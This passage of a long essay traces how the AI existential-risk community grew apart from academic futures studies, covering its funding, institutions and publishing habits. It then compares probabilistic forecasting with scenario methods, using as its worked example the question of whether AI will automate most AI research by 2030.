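LessWrong and Yudkowsky's other writing became a way into the field. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent researchers credit his essays and his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, with their decision to work on AI safety. Students in the 1970s could enter futures studies through the course in Dubrovnik or a degree in Massachusetts, while a student who wanted to work on AI risk in 2012 could start with a website. That student would have met Bostrom's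 ideas there long before hearing of Bertrand de Jouvenel.

*From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discussed AI risk around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, notes that the forum has received little academic attention despite its influence.

Effective altruism began with efforts to relieve poverty. Ord read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give the price of the coat to save a child far away. He looked up which charities did the most good for their money and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill), a graduate student who then helped him found Giving What We Can. Its members give a tenth of their earnings to effective charities.

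Ord was also one of Bostrom's earliest hires, so the movement and the institute shared a founder. As longtermism spread among effective altruists, more of their money and recruits went to existential risk. Beard and Torres say that the vast majority of first-wave researchers embraced the movement, and that it helped found the Cambridge centre in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. These institutions owed their existence to people who already agreed that extinction was an urgent subject, so their founders did not have to persuade a futures department that it was.

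### Grants from technology fortunes

Few traditional funders would have paid for this work. Sandberg explains that they prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear academic discipline, and the Oxford institute started with none of these. Martin's school provided most of its money for the first decade. Later the largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The figures below come from Sandberg for Oxford, from EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* for MIRI and from Transformer for Coefficient Giving's recent spending.

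| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | James Martin, through his Oxford school | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | The same school's technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Private individuals | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
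| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | Over $14.7 million | To July 2022 |
| Non-profits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI | Coefficient Giving | Over $205 million | From January 2024 to late 2025 |

The 2018 grant was about three times the £4.2 million that the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had given the Oxford institute in its first decade. It was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but the institute never spent much of it because the faculty restricted hiring. Money also came from other technology fortunes. Elon Musk funded technical work on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021, mostly from a gift of cryptocurrency. In 2022 the Future Fund of Sam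 Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, made large grants to longtermist causes. The fund closed that November when his exchange collapsed in fraud.

Private money changed what researchers had to do to get paid. Sandberg quotes an online comment, written when the institute was short of money, complaining that it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less important work. He says members then felt strong pressure to write papers that academics would recognise. Open Philanthropy shared the institute's mission and attached few conditions to its funding, so researchers could follow their own priorities with little need to care what neighbouring disciplines thought.

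Beard and Torres suggest that dependence on one funder may have led some researchers to keep quiet about their criticisms of effective altruism for fear of losing funding. Transformer, which also gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, has nonetheless published a critical account of the ties between the funder and the organisations it supports. The funder's staff, its grantees and the employees of AI companies often live in the same few cities and are friends, former colleagues or couples.

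Futures scholars instead earn their living from university teaching, consultancy and foresight exercises for ministries and companies. A client usually wants help with its own decisions over a period it can plan for, so a futurist who spent years on human extinction would have trouble finding clients to pay for the work. A donor who believes that AI might kill everyone will fund it. The two groups rarely competed for the same money, and neither needed the other's recommendation to get it.

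### Hiring and publishing

The Oxford institute tried to hire people universities tended to overlook. Sandberg says it cared about insight and intellectual honesty and played down credentials. It took chances on people by offering them two- or three-year contracts, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. But outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and the rules favoured people who had been postdocs at elite universities. Senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were nearly impossible, so Oxford might have stopped Bostrom from hiring a senior futurist even if he had wanted one.

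The two communities also diverged in how they publish. Many AI safety researchers now post their findings on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a more selective site connected to it, or put papers online without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers who expect human-level AI within two years have little patience for journals, and futures journals are no faster than others.

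David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they did not know how to write that sort of paper, or were too busy. Others said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The Alignment Forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

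This way of publishing leads AI safety researchers to neglect even closely related fields. Some specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, complain that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a similar gap between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and surveillance. Its network analysis of more than 6,000 papers showed that researchers mostly connected with others in their own field and that links between the two fields were fragile. These fields have little contact even though they study the same systems, often at the same companies. It is therefore unsurprising that AI safety and futures studies also have little contact, and special hostility is not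 needed to explain it.

Forum publishing probably made the gap between the two groups harder to close, but it cannot have been the original cause. The Oxford institute published dozens of journal papers in its first two years, before LessWrong existed, and those papers did not create a lasting connection with futures studies.

The AI safety community does make connections where it needs them. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in 2026, maps collaborations in a selection of AI safety publications. It finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and commercial companies. The connections in its analysis are to places where people build AI.

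### Oxford closes the institute

In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the closure on a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". It took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

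Sandberg also lists the institute's own failures. Its members put too little effort into university politics and social ties to keep a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times, they made serious mistakes by misjudging how other parts of the university would take a message. He writes that misunderstandings multiply when two groups' ways of thinking and communicating become too different, and he recommends finding people who can translate between them. The institute also kept its informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 staff.

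Ough's interviews support this account. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Nearly all of this comes from the institute's side. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university gave Ough only a general statement about reviewing its research structures.

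In January 2023 Bostrom heard that Émile Torres, Beard's co-author and by then a critic of longtermism, was likely to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it Bostrom had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He released the email himself, called it disgusting and apologized. The episode gave outsiders another reason to avoid the community, two months after Bankman-Fried's collapse had embarrassed effective altruists.

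None of this involved futurists. But the institute could not stay on good terms with its own department because they disagreed about what counted as good work. It was even less likely to build a relationship with a scattered field that had different standards and no say over the institute's budget.

### An outside look at the community

The most detailed study of how the community sustains itself comes from Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and colleagues. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four of the community's activities: building an online community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research and running prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the 2024 study as an ethnography, meaning that it was based on observing the community in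 its own settings, such as forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings, then realises that the same community has shaped their career and private life and is shaping what politicians think about AI. At each step the student has something to read and someone to give advice, but nothing directs them to another field that studies the future.

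*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights other findings from the study. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, has its own jargon and close networks, and influences policy far more than its size would suggest. Ahmed and colleagues see a risk of monoculture, in which everyone makes the same assumptions and nobody is well placed to notice when those assumptions are wrong.

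Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community and deliberately left out parallel ones, so they cannot say whether it is more closed than other fields. Futures studies also has its own jargon, and many of its early members knew each other from the same conferences and summer courses. The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose editors argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Readers may discount the study's tone for that reason, but much of its description agrees with what insiders such as Sandberg and Krueger say.

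Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post received three comments. One complained that the text was hard to read and lacked a clear takeaway, another suggested better formatting, and in the third the poster explained that it was not their paper. This is a tiny sample, but it doesn't suggest that the community was eager to discuss what outsiders think of it.

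Ahmed and colleagues treat forecasting as one of the four activities through which the community shapes its members. As part of joining, recruits learn to make numerical forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, a practice many futurists would consider a mistake.

### Back to RAND

Jason Matheny's career connects the Oxford institute to RAND, the organisation that futures studies had defined itself against. Matheny wrote about human extinction early on, and Gleiberman cites a 2006 paper of his alongside Bostrom's work on colonising space. He spent some time at the Oxford institute and then joined IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, where he started a large tournament to test how well people could forecast world events and later became director. In 2019 he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, one of the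 think tanks that Beard and Torres say effective altruism supported. After a period in the Biden White House, he became RAND's president in July 2022.

Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The grants gave people worried about AI risk a place in an institution that officials already trusted. RAND gets most of its money from the American government, so the grants did not make it an arm of effective altruism.

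The arrangement resembled the monopoly on foresight that Jungk and Galtung had feared, although they had in mind a military client and the new donor was a private foundation trying to prevent a catastrophe. No continuous tradition connects RAND's forecasters of 1964 to its AI researchers today. The existential risk community adopted expert surveys and probability estimates for its own reasons and reached RAND more than fifty years later. After that, it could reach American policymakers directly and had even less need of futurists to introduce it.

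### What separate institutions can explain

The separate beginnings of the two communities are well documented. The founders of the AI existential risk community met on transhumanist mailing lists, worked for institutes funded by sympathetic donors, and increasingly wrote for forums that they or their friends ran. Academic futurists had different journals, employers and clients. This separation may have caused the two communities to neglect each other, but that is an inference, and there is a good objection to it.

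Independent funding allowed the Oxford institute's researchers to ignore futures studies but did not require them to. The institute worked with many groups that were funded separately from it. It spent years modelling risk with Amlin, sent its members to AI conferences, briefed the British parliament, and attended demography workshops and geopolitics gatherings. Its researchers were curious and regularly crossed disciplinary boundaries.

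The institute worked most closely with outside groups that had something it needed. Amlin brought £0.9 million, though Sandberg admits that the research was not a natural fit. AI researchers could decide whether safety work counted as science, and their companies would build the AI systems. Futures studies had little money, and its approval would not have impressed machine learning researchers. Its methods for thinking about the long-term future would have appealed only to researchers who believed the methods worked.

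## What each side thinks prediction can do

Futurists often say that nobody can predict the future, and AI risk researchers often reply that anyone who makes a plan is already predicting it. They disagree partly because they define "prediction" differently. Many futurists mean a confident statement of what will happen, while forecasters mean any claim with a probability attached. The two sides also disagree about what to give a decision-maker who must act under uncertainty.

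### No facts about the future

De Jouvenel's claim that there are no facts about the future rests on the distinction between two Latin words, *facta* (things done) and *futura* (things to come). People can check a claim about the past, at least in principle, but they must wait until 2030 to check a claim about 2030. They cannot change what has happened, but they may act before 2030 to make that claim false.

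De Jouvenel's claim rules out less than it seems to, because a forecast about 2030 will still turn out right or wrong, and people can hold it with more or less confidence before then. He accepted this. He thought that people form expectations all day long and that systematic forecasting was an attempt to do it better. The title of *The Art of Conjecture* echoes Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), a founding work of probability theory. Bernoulli defined the art as evaluating probabilities as exactly as possible, and *bertrand de jouvenel collected quotes* (2019), a blogger's selection of passages, includes a definition that closely follows his.

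De Jouvenel objected to the urge to "quantify at any cost" and compared people who expect a formula to reveal the future with believers in witchcraft. But he thought writing a supposition as a formula had the great merit of making people notice what they are assuming. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) praise Tom Davidson's model of AI progress for almost the same reason. The model estimates how fast AI would improve once AI systems did some of the research, and they think its main contribution is to make the necessary assumptions explicit.

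Jim Dator, who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades, says that nothing in society beyond the trivial can be *precisely* predicted, because society is not a machine whose future states someone could calculate. This is an argument only against precision. The first of his half-joking laws, in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* (1995), sounds more absolute but gives a weaker reason: "'the future' cannot be 'predicted' because 'the future' does not exist". Taken literally, this would rule out predicting eclipses, since next year's eclipse does not exist yet. Dator thinks futurists should forecast "alternative futures", and he recommends following generations through their life cycles, which works because everyone who will be forty in 2050 has already been born.

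Dator also holds that what people call "the most likely future" is often one of the least likely, because new technologies change behaviour and values in ways that look ridiculous beforehand. This is itself a claim about probabilities, and testing it would mean collecting the futures that people had called most likely and counting how many came true. A weaker version of the claim can be defended without that count. If a team describes twenty detailed futures, even the most likely may have only a one-in-ten chance, so a ministry that plans for that one alone will probably have planned for the wrong one.

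Forecasts about science raise a harder problem. Kristóf and Nováky discuss Karl Popper's account of historicism, the belief that history follows laws that would let people predict it. Popper argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher likewise argues that we can't foresee much of what people will later know. The date when machines can do most AI research may depend on methods nobody has thought of yet. In 2026 nobody can describe a training method that researchers will invent in 2029, since describing it would be inventing it. But people can still estimate the odds that some method will get a machine past a defined test by then. So Popper's argument rules out predicting what a discovery will be, and makes predicting its date less reliable.

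### Prediction inside futures studies

Futures studies never gave up forecasting altogether. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a field that uses both probabilistic forecasts, such as trend analysis, and qualitative methods. But most futurists avoid the word "prediction", though the Yale sociologist Wendell Bell wanted to keep it.

Wendell Bell argued that people rely on predictions every day, and that scientists use them to find out whether their hypotheses are false. He defined a prediction as a statement about how the future might turn out, which could be conditional, uncertain and open to correction. Peter Bishop, who chaired the futures programme at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, reviewed Bell's book in the newsletter Actuarial Futures (1998). He wrote that several futurists, including Eleonora Barbieri Masini and Daniel Bell, disagreed with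 this definition and kept "prediction" for claims about what will happen and "forecast" for claims about what might.

Bishop's own objection was that futurists would lose a way to distinguish themselves from demographers, economists and market researchers. He wrote that futurists stress how much their forecasts depend on circumstances, and that accepting Bell's definition would stop them from making "that all important distinction". This objection concerns professional identity and doesn't answer Bell's argument about knowledge. It also suggests that by the 1990s avoiding the word "prediction" had become a sign of belonging to the field. At a session recorded by the Society of Actuaries (1998), a speaker explaining futurism to actuaries pointed out that the preferred definition contained neither "forecasting" nor "prediction".

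Bell's theory of knowledge, critical realism, does not require certainty, so people can be justified in believing something that later proves false. Bell saw little philosophical difference in this respect between beliefs about the past and beliefs about the future. Paul Aligica reaches a similar position in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies*. An older philosophy of science held that prediction and explanation have the same logical structure and that both are derived from general laws. This made futures studies look hopeless, because society has few such laws. Aligica answers that a predictive argument needs to offer evidence for its conclusion but does not have to prove it.

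In *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, Bell (2005) called for standards as well as tolerance. He urged futurists to try hard to falsify their own claims and to provisionally accept those that survived. Otherwise, he warned, academic colleagues would rightly dismiss the field as nonsense. He also thought futurists had a special duty not to mislead people, because people act on what futurists tell them. An AI forecaster would agree with nearly all of this, but Bell's test suits definite claims better than probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that does not falsify the forecast.

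Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist who studied at the University of Hawaii, changed the argument by asking what a forecast is for. In a 1990 article in *Futures*, he distinguished predictive, cultural and critical approaches. Someone taking the predictive approach tries to know the future better and control it, and might ask when AGI will arrive. Someone taking the cultural approach studies what the future means to different peoples, and might ask whether Japanese and American engineers imagine the same thing by a thinking machine. Someone taking the critical approach questions the question itself, and might ask why people speak of AGI "arriving", as if it would happen on its own, when particular companies are choosing to build it.

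None of this rules out forecasting. Inayatullah recommended using all three approaches, so someone who forecasts population should also ask how different civilisations view population, and then why it was chosen as the thing to count. A forecaster could accept that advice, and the two sides differ over how much of a limited budget to spend on forecasting.

### Forecasts that people react to

A forecast can also change what happens. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecaster who allows for people's reactions can still be right, and Gordon and Helmer made the same point in their Delphi report ten years later. But even a correct forecast can steer events, as one did in the computer chip industry. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers turned the observation into an industry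 plan, since any company that improved its chips more slowly would fall behind its rivals. Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

Forecasts of early AGI might help bring it about by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming governments into regulation. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that even forecasts by superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, could make the predicted outcome more likely. She also argues that predictions "close off the future". Predicting a single outcome might well do that, but a probability of 60% leaves 40% for everything else, although newspapers may report the likelier outcome as certain.

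Forecasters can partly remedy this by giving conditional forecasts. They might put the chance of an event at 60% if the government does nothing and 45% if it passes a certain law. Such a forecast treats the future as something people can choose, as futurists asked, and estimates how much the choice matters. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% whether any action would change the figure. Conditional forecasts don't help if everyone who makes them also has a stake in them. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same mistakes.

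### Acting as if you had a number

The risk community's main argument for stating probabilities is that decisions already imply them. For example, a minister can spend £10 million on a team that would certainly prevent a £100 million loss if AI takes over most AI research by 2030. If money is all that matters and she refuses, she is acting as if the chance were below 10%, even if she tells parliament that nobody can predict such things. On this view, she should state her estimate so that others can criticise it.

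Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti formalised this argument in the 1920s and 1930s, using bets. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance of happening and also a 60% chance of not happening should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it happens and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. He pays £1.20 and gets back £1 either way. To avoid guaranteed losses of this kind, his degrees of confidence have to obey the rules of probability.

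The argument is good, but it proves less than its users sometimes suppose. The minister's refusal only puts an upper limit on her probability, which could be 9% or 0.1%. Leonard Savage's later version gets exact numbers by assuming that a rational person can rank every pair of options, which someone facing a very unfamiliar future may be unable to do. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 how natural it is to break Savage's rules. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if there were fewer than 30 black balls, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if there were more than 30. No single probability for black fits both choices. Some philosophers call this a mistake. Others call it reasonable caution, and someone who agrees with them can act sensibly using a range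 of probabilities.

In a guide to risk research for effective altruists and forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke reports that scholars disagree about whether uncertainty can always be measured, but tend to treat some of it as too extreme to quantify in practice. He also complains that some effective altruists have absorbed Toby Ord's table of existential risk probabilities without examining the threats behind it. He is criticising how people use numbers, and the same criticism applies to people who memorise scenarios.

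These objections leave a more modest case for numbers, which is that words are more ambiguous. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, asked the analysts what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from one in five to four in five, though they had all signed the same sentence. Giving a range such as 20–40% avoids that confusion without implying an exact estimate.

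Numerical forecasts can also be scored. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score whose usual form today is (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 0.1 scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so, but 0.33 by exaggerating to 0.9.

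A good score requires more than calibration. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says 90% on 30 days, 27 of which are wet, and about 4% on the other 70, three of which are wet. She is just as well calibrated and gets a better score, about 0.06. Judging a forecaster this way takes many forecasts, and AGI is a single event that has not happened. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses, since a good record on questions about the next year may not carry over to AGI.

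### A forecast for 2030

The difference between the two approaches is easiest to see when they are applied to the question of whether AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2030. A forecaster would begin by defining the event, which is difficult. For example, language models drafted most of the text of the report by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed, checked and revised it. AI did most of the work if the measure is word count, but not if it is responsibility for the conclusions.

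The wording of a question can change the forecast. A laboratory's staff might spend 60% of their hours in 2025 writing code and running experiments, and 40% deciding what to try. If AI took over all the coding and experiments by 2030, it would be doing 60% of the staff's 2025 work. But the staff would then spend all their time deciding what to try, so a survey of their hours that year would show no automation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

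A usable definition might be that, by 31 December 2030, an outside evaluator with access to a leading AI company reports that AI systems do more than half of the research work the company's staff did in 2025, measured in hours, without step-by-step help. This can be checked only if an evaluator gets access, so a "no" in 2030 could mean that no evaluator did. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the companies.

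The next step is to find a base rate, meaning how often such things happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude one. If something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI research began as a field in 1956, so 70 years have passed without the event, and the chance for the next four years is 4/75, or about 5%. Counting only from 2012, when the current methods took off, gives 4/19, or about 21%. Neither starting date is obviously right, and the later one makes the estimate about four times as high.

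The forecaster then looks for a measured trend. The American evaluator METR tracks the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. Starting from 27 hours, the forecaster can use either rate to calculate when models would reach a longer horizon.

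| Length of task for a person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | July 2030 |

On either trend, models would finish year-long tasks before the deadline, which is a strong reason to go well above 5%. But they would fail at them half the time, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which much research lacks. Extrapolating a trend also doesn't show whether it will change.

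Several forecasters weigh the evidence separately and then combine their answers. Suppose five of them give probabilities of 0.1, 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85 that automation will arrive by 2030. The median is 0.6. If they then find new evidence that is three times as likely if automation will arrive by 2030 as if it won't, the odds rise from 3:2 to 9:2, and the probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.82. At the end of 2030, each forecast receives a Brier score for accuracy.

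The forecast gives a decision-maker a number to compare with other risks, a list of the evidence that would change it, and eventually a track record that shows whose judgement to trust. The score comes too late to help with this decision, although shorter-term questions, such as METR's figure for the end of 2027, give earlier feedback. The forecast also doesn't cover what the world would be like if the answer were yes, or whether anyone should want that.

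### A futures exercise on the same question

A futures team might start with two-axis scenarios, a technique that Peter Schwartz and the Global Business Network popularised in the 1990s. The team lists the forces that could shape the outcome, picks two that are important and very uncertain, and uses them as the axes. Here one axis could be how much of the research AI does, and the other who can measure it.

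| | Only the companies can measure it | Outside evaluators can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | Companies advertise breakthroughs that nobody can check. After several false alarms, officials stop listening. | Officials see that progress is slower than they feared, and cut the evaluators' budget. |
| AI does most of the research | Systems improve sharply inside the laboratories. The government finds out from a product launch or an accident. | Officials have months of warning and spend them arguing about whether to slow down while rivals abroad continue. |

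The team then tries out policies in each future. A law that applies only when a company releases a product would fail in the bottom left-hand scenario, because the important changes happen before release. The team can make this useful discovery without estimating a probability. The evaluators' budget cut is also useful, because it shows how good news could leave the government unprepared later.

But the table gives no reason to worry more about one box than another, and readers may assume that all four are equally likely. A different pair of axes, such as the supply of chips and public hostility to AI, would produce different surprises. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) distinguishes the method of Dator's Hawaii group from most scenario planning. The group starts from four recurring images of the future (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) and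 works out what each would mean for the subject. This makes it harder to leave out collapse when the client finds it unpleasant.

Nobody can give a scenario a Brier score, but readers can judge its reasoning. In *What can we know about the future* (2021), Clardy proposes using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to make futures work more credible. In Toulmin's model, an author sets out a claim, the evidence for it, the principle that connects the two, how strongly the claim holds (which a forecaster would express as a probability), and what would defeat it.

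Backcasting goes in the opposite direction from a forecast. A team chooses a preferred outcome and works back to the present, asking at each step what must already be in place. Suppose it wants a 2030 in which AI does much of the research and a public body can stop a dangerous project in time. By 2029 that body would need a year of comparable figures from every leading company to recognise an unusual jump. Collecting them would require legal access to the companies during 2028 and, in 2027, an agreed way of measuring automation. Companies may be reluctant to share figures while their rivals don't, so talks would have to start almost at once.

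The decision-maker now has a sequence of deadlines, but she does not know whether the plan is likely to work or whether events will make it obsolete. If most AI research is automated by mid-2028, figures that become useful in 2029 will come too late. She needs a forecast to estimate how likely automation is by that date.

Inayatullah's causal layered analysis, set out in *Futures* in 1998, starts from how people talk about a problem and works down through four levels. The top level is the litany, the headlines and figures that people commonly repeat. For this question, the litany would include time horizons, percentages of code written by AI, and news stories about machines that build themselves.

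The layer below the litany consists of social causes, the explanations an economist or policy analyst would give. Companies spend enormous sums on AI partly because they fear a competitor will make advances before they do. They keep their research data secret, and governments depend on them for expertise. Policy responses at this level include disclosure rules and public evaluators.

The next level is worldview, the beliefs that make those causes seem natural. People who ask what percentage of research is automated treat research as an output that can be produced faster, like steel. They also tend to assume that faster is better unless something goes wrong. Someone who thinks of science as a community that argues, trains its successors and answers for its mistakes would doubt that a machine could take over 60% of it.

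The bottom layer consists of myths and metaphors. The obvious metaphor is a race with one track, where stopping means losing. The team then tries a different metaphor and works out what it would change in each layer above. With apprenticeship, for example, the machine is a beginner whose work a master inspects before letting it work alone. This fits a worldview in which trust has to be earned, and at the level of social causes it suggests licensing in stages. The headline figure would become how much of AI's research a competent person has checked, instead of how much research AI does.

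That last question is a good one, and a forecaster who accepted the original wording would probably not have asked it. But a better metaphor does not remove the competitors. The method also offers no way to test whether the race is really the myth at work, and two skilled analysts could identify different myths.

### Planning without agreed odds

The two approaches are most alike in planning under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Planners then look for robust policies, which do reasonably well in many futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AI. They would ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive, and they want officials to reconsider their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research. Much of this advice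 is close to Dator's views, although Sarma and colleagues take their model from defence planners, who prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability.

Robust planning reduces the need for probabilities but does not remove it. Suppose that waiting costs a government 100 if automation comes by 2030 and nothing if it doesn't, and that preparing costs 20 in the first case and 10 in the second. A planner who wants to minimize the worst possible regret prepares, because waiting costs 80 more than preparing if automation comes, while preparing costs only 10 more than waiting if it doesn't. Preparing has a lower average cost whenever the probability of automation by 2030 is above one in nine, or about 11%. Four of the five imaginary forecasters are above that line, so those four can disagree about the probability and still support preparing.

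The fifth, at 10%, would narrowly prefer to wait. If the true chance were 1%, preparing would cost about ten times as much on average as waiting. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that pointing to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Planners have to decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for, and that decision is a rough judgement of probability even if they don't call it one.

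Different working habits might therefore keep the two communities apart, even though their disagreements about prediction do not have to. Forecasters look for a clear question and a score, which a causal layered analysis does not provide, while futurists look for alternatives and hidden assumptions and see little of either in a probability like 0.6. We can reasonably infer that each side often mistook the other's work for a poor version of its own. But this cannot explain in general why people ignore futures studies. Sanchez and colleagues found that researchers in human–computer interaction have also had little to do with the field, even though they write scenarios all the time and have no comparable quarrel over probabilities.

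## What tests of forecasts and scenarios have found

Some of the disagreement about prediction can be tested. Researchers can check whether old forecasts came true, and they can compare organisations that write scenarios with organisations that don't. They have done far more checking of forecasts than comparing of organisations. Most of the careful work covers forecasts a few months or years ahead, although both communities care most about decades.

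### Marking the 1964 Delphi study

Gordon (2016), one of the two men who ran RAND's 1964 study, reviews its forecasts in *The Delphi Method*. He lists 13 that were on target, including organ transplants, automated translation, centralised data banks and more reliable weather forecasts. He also lists five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation, limited weather control, people landing on Mars and a world population below six billion in 2000.

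Gordon calls his review cursory and doesn't explain how he chose the eighteen items, so his thirteen hits may make the record look better than it was. The science panel alone considered 49 items. One of his hits is oral contraceptives, which American doctors had been prescribing since 1960, before the study. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, Bauman (2020) points out that the population forecast was about 80 years off. The panel expected eight billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

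Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, doubts that anyone can score items like these. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives four examples from 1964, three of which are on Gordon's list. The word "reliable" doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast must be. A data bank with "wide access" could serve thousands of people or billions, and the decade in which the forecast comes true depends on which is meant. "General immunization" might mean one vaccine against everything, which nobody has, or widely available vaccines against several diseases, which would turn Gordon's miss into a hit.

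A better test, for the items that are clear enough, is whether about half of the events happened by the panel's 50% dates and nine tenths by its 90% dates. Nobody seems to have published that count. Gordon mentions a review from 1970, but few of the dates had passed by then.

RAND tested the Delphi method on questions whose answers it could check. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that accuracy improved from round to round. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) compared how groups answered prediction questions with how they answered questions about facts that people could look up, and got usable answers to 32 of 40 questions. A group's level of agreement and its rating of its own knowledge were better guides to accuracy for the predictions than for the facts. That was encouraging, since people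 who use Delphi studies tend to treat agreement as a good sign.

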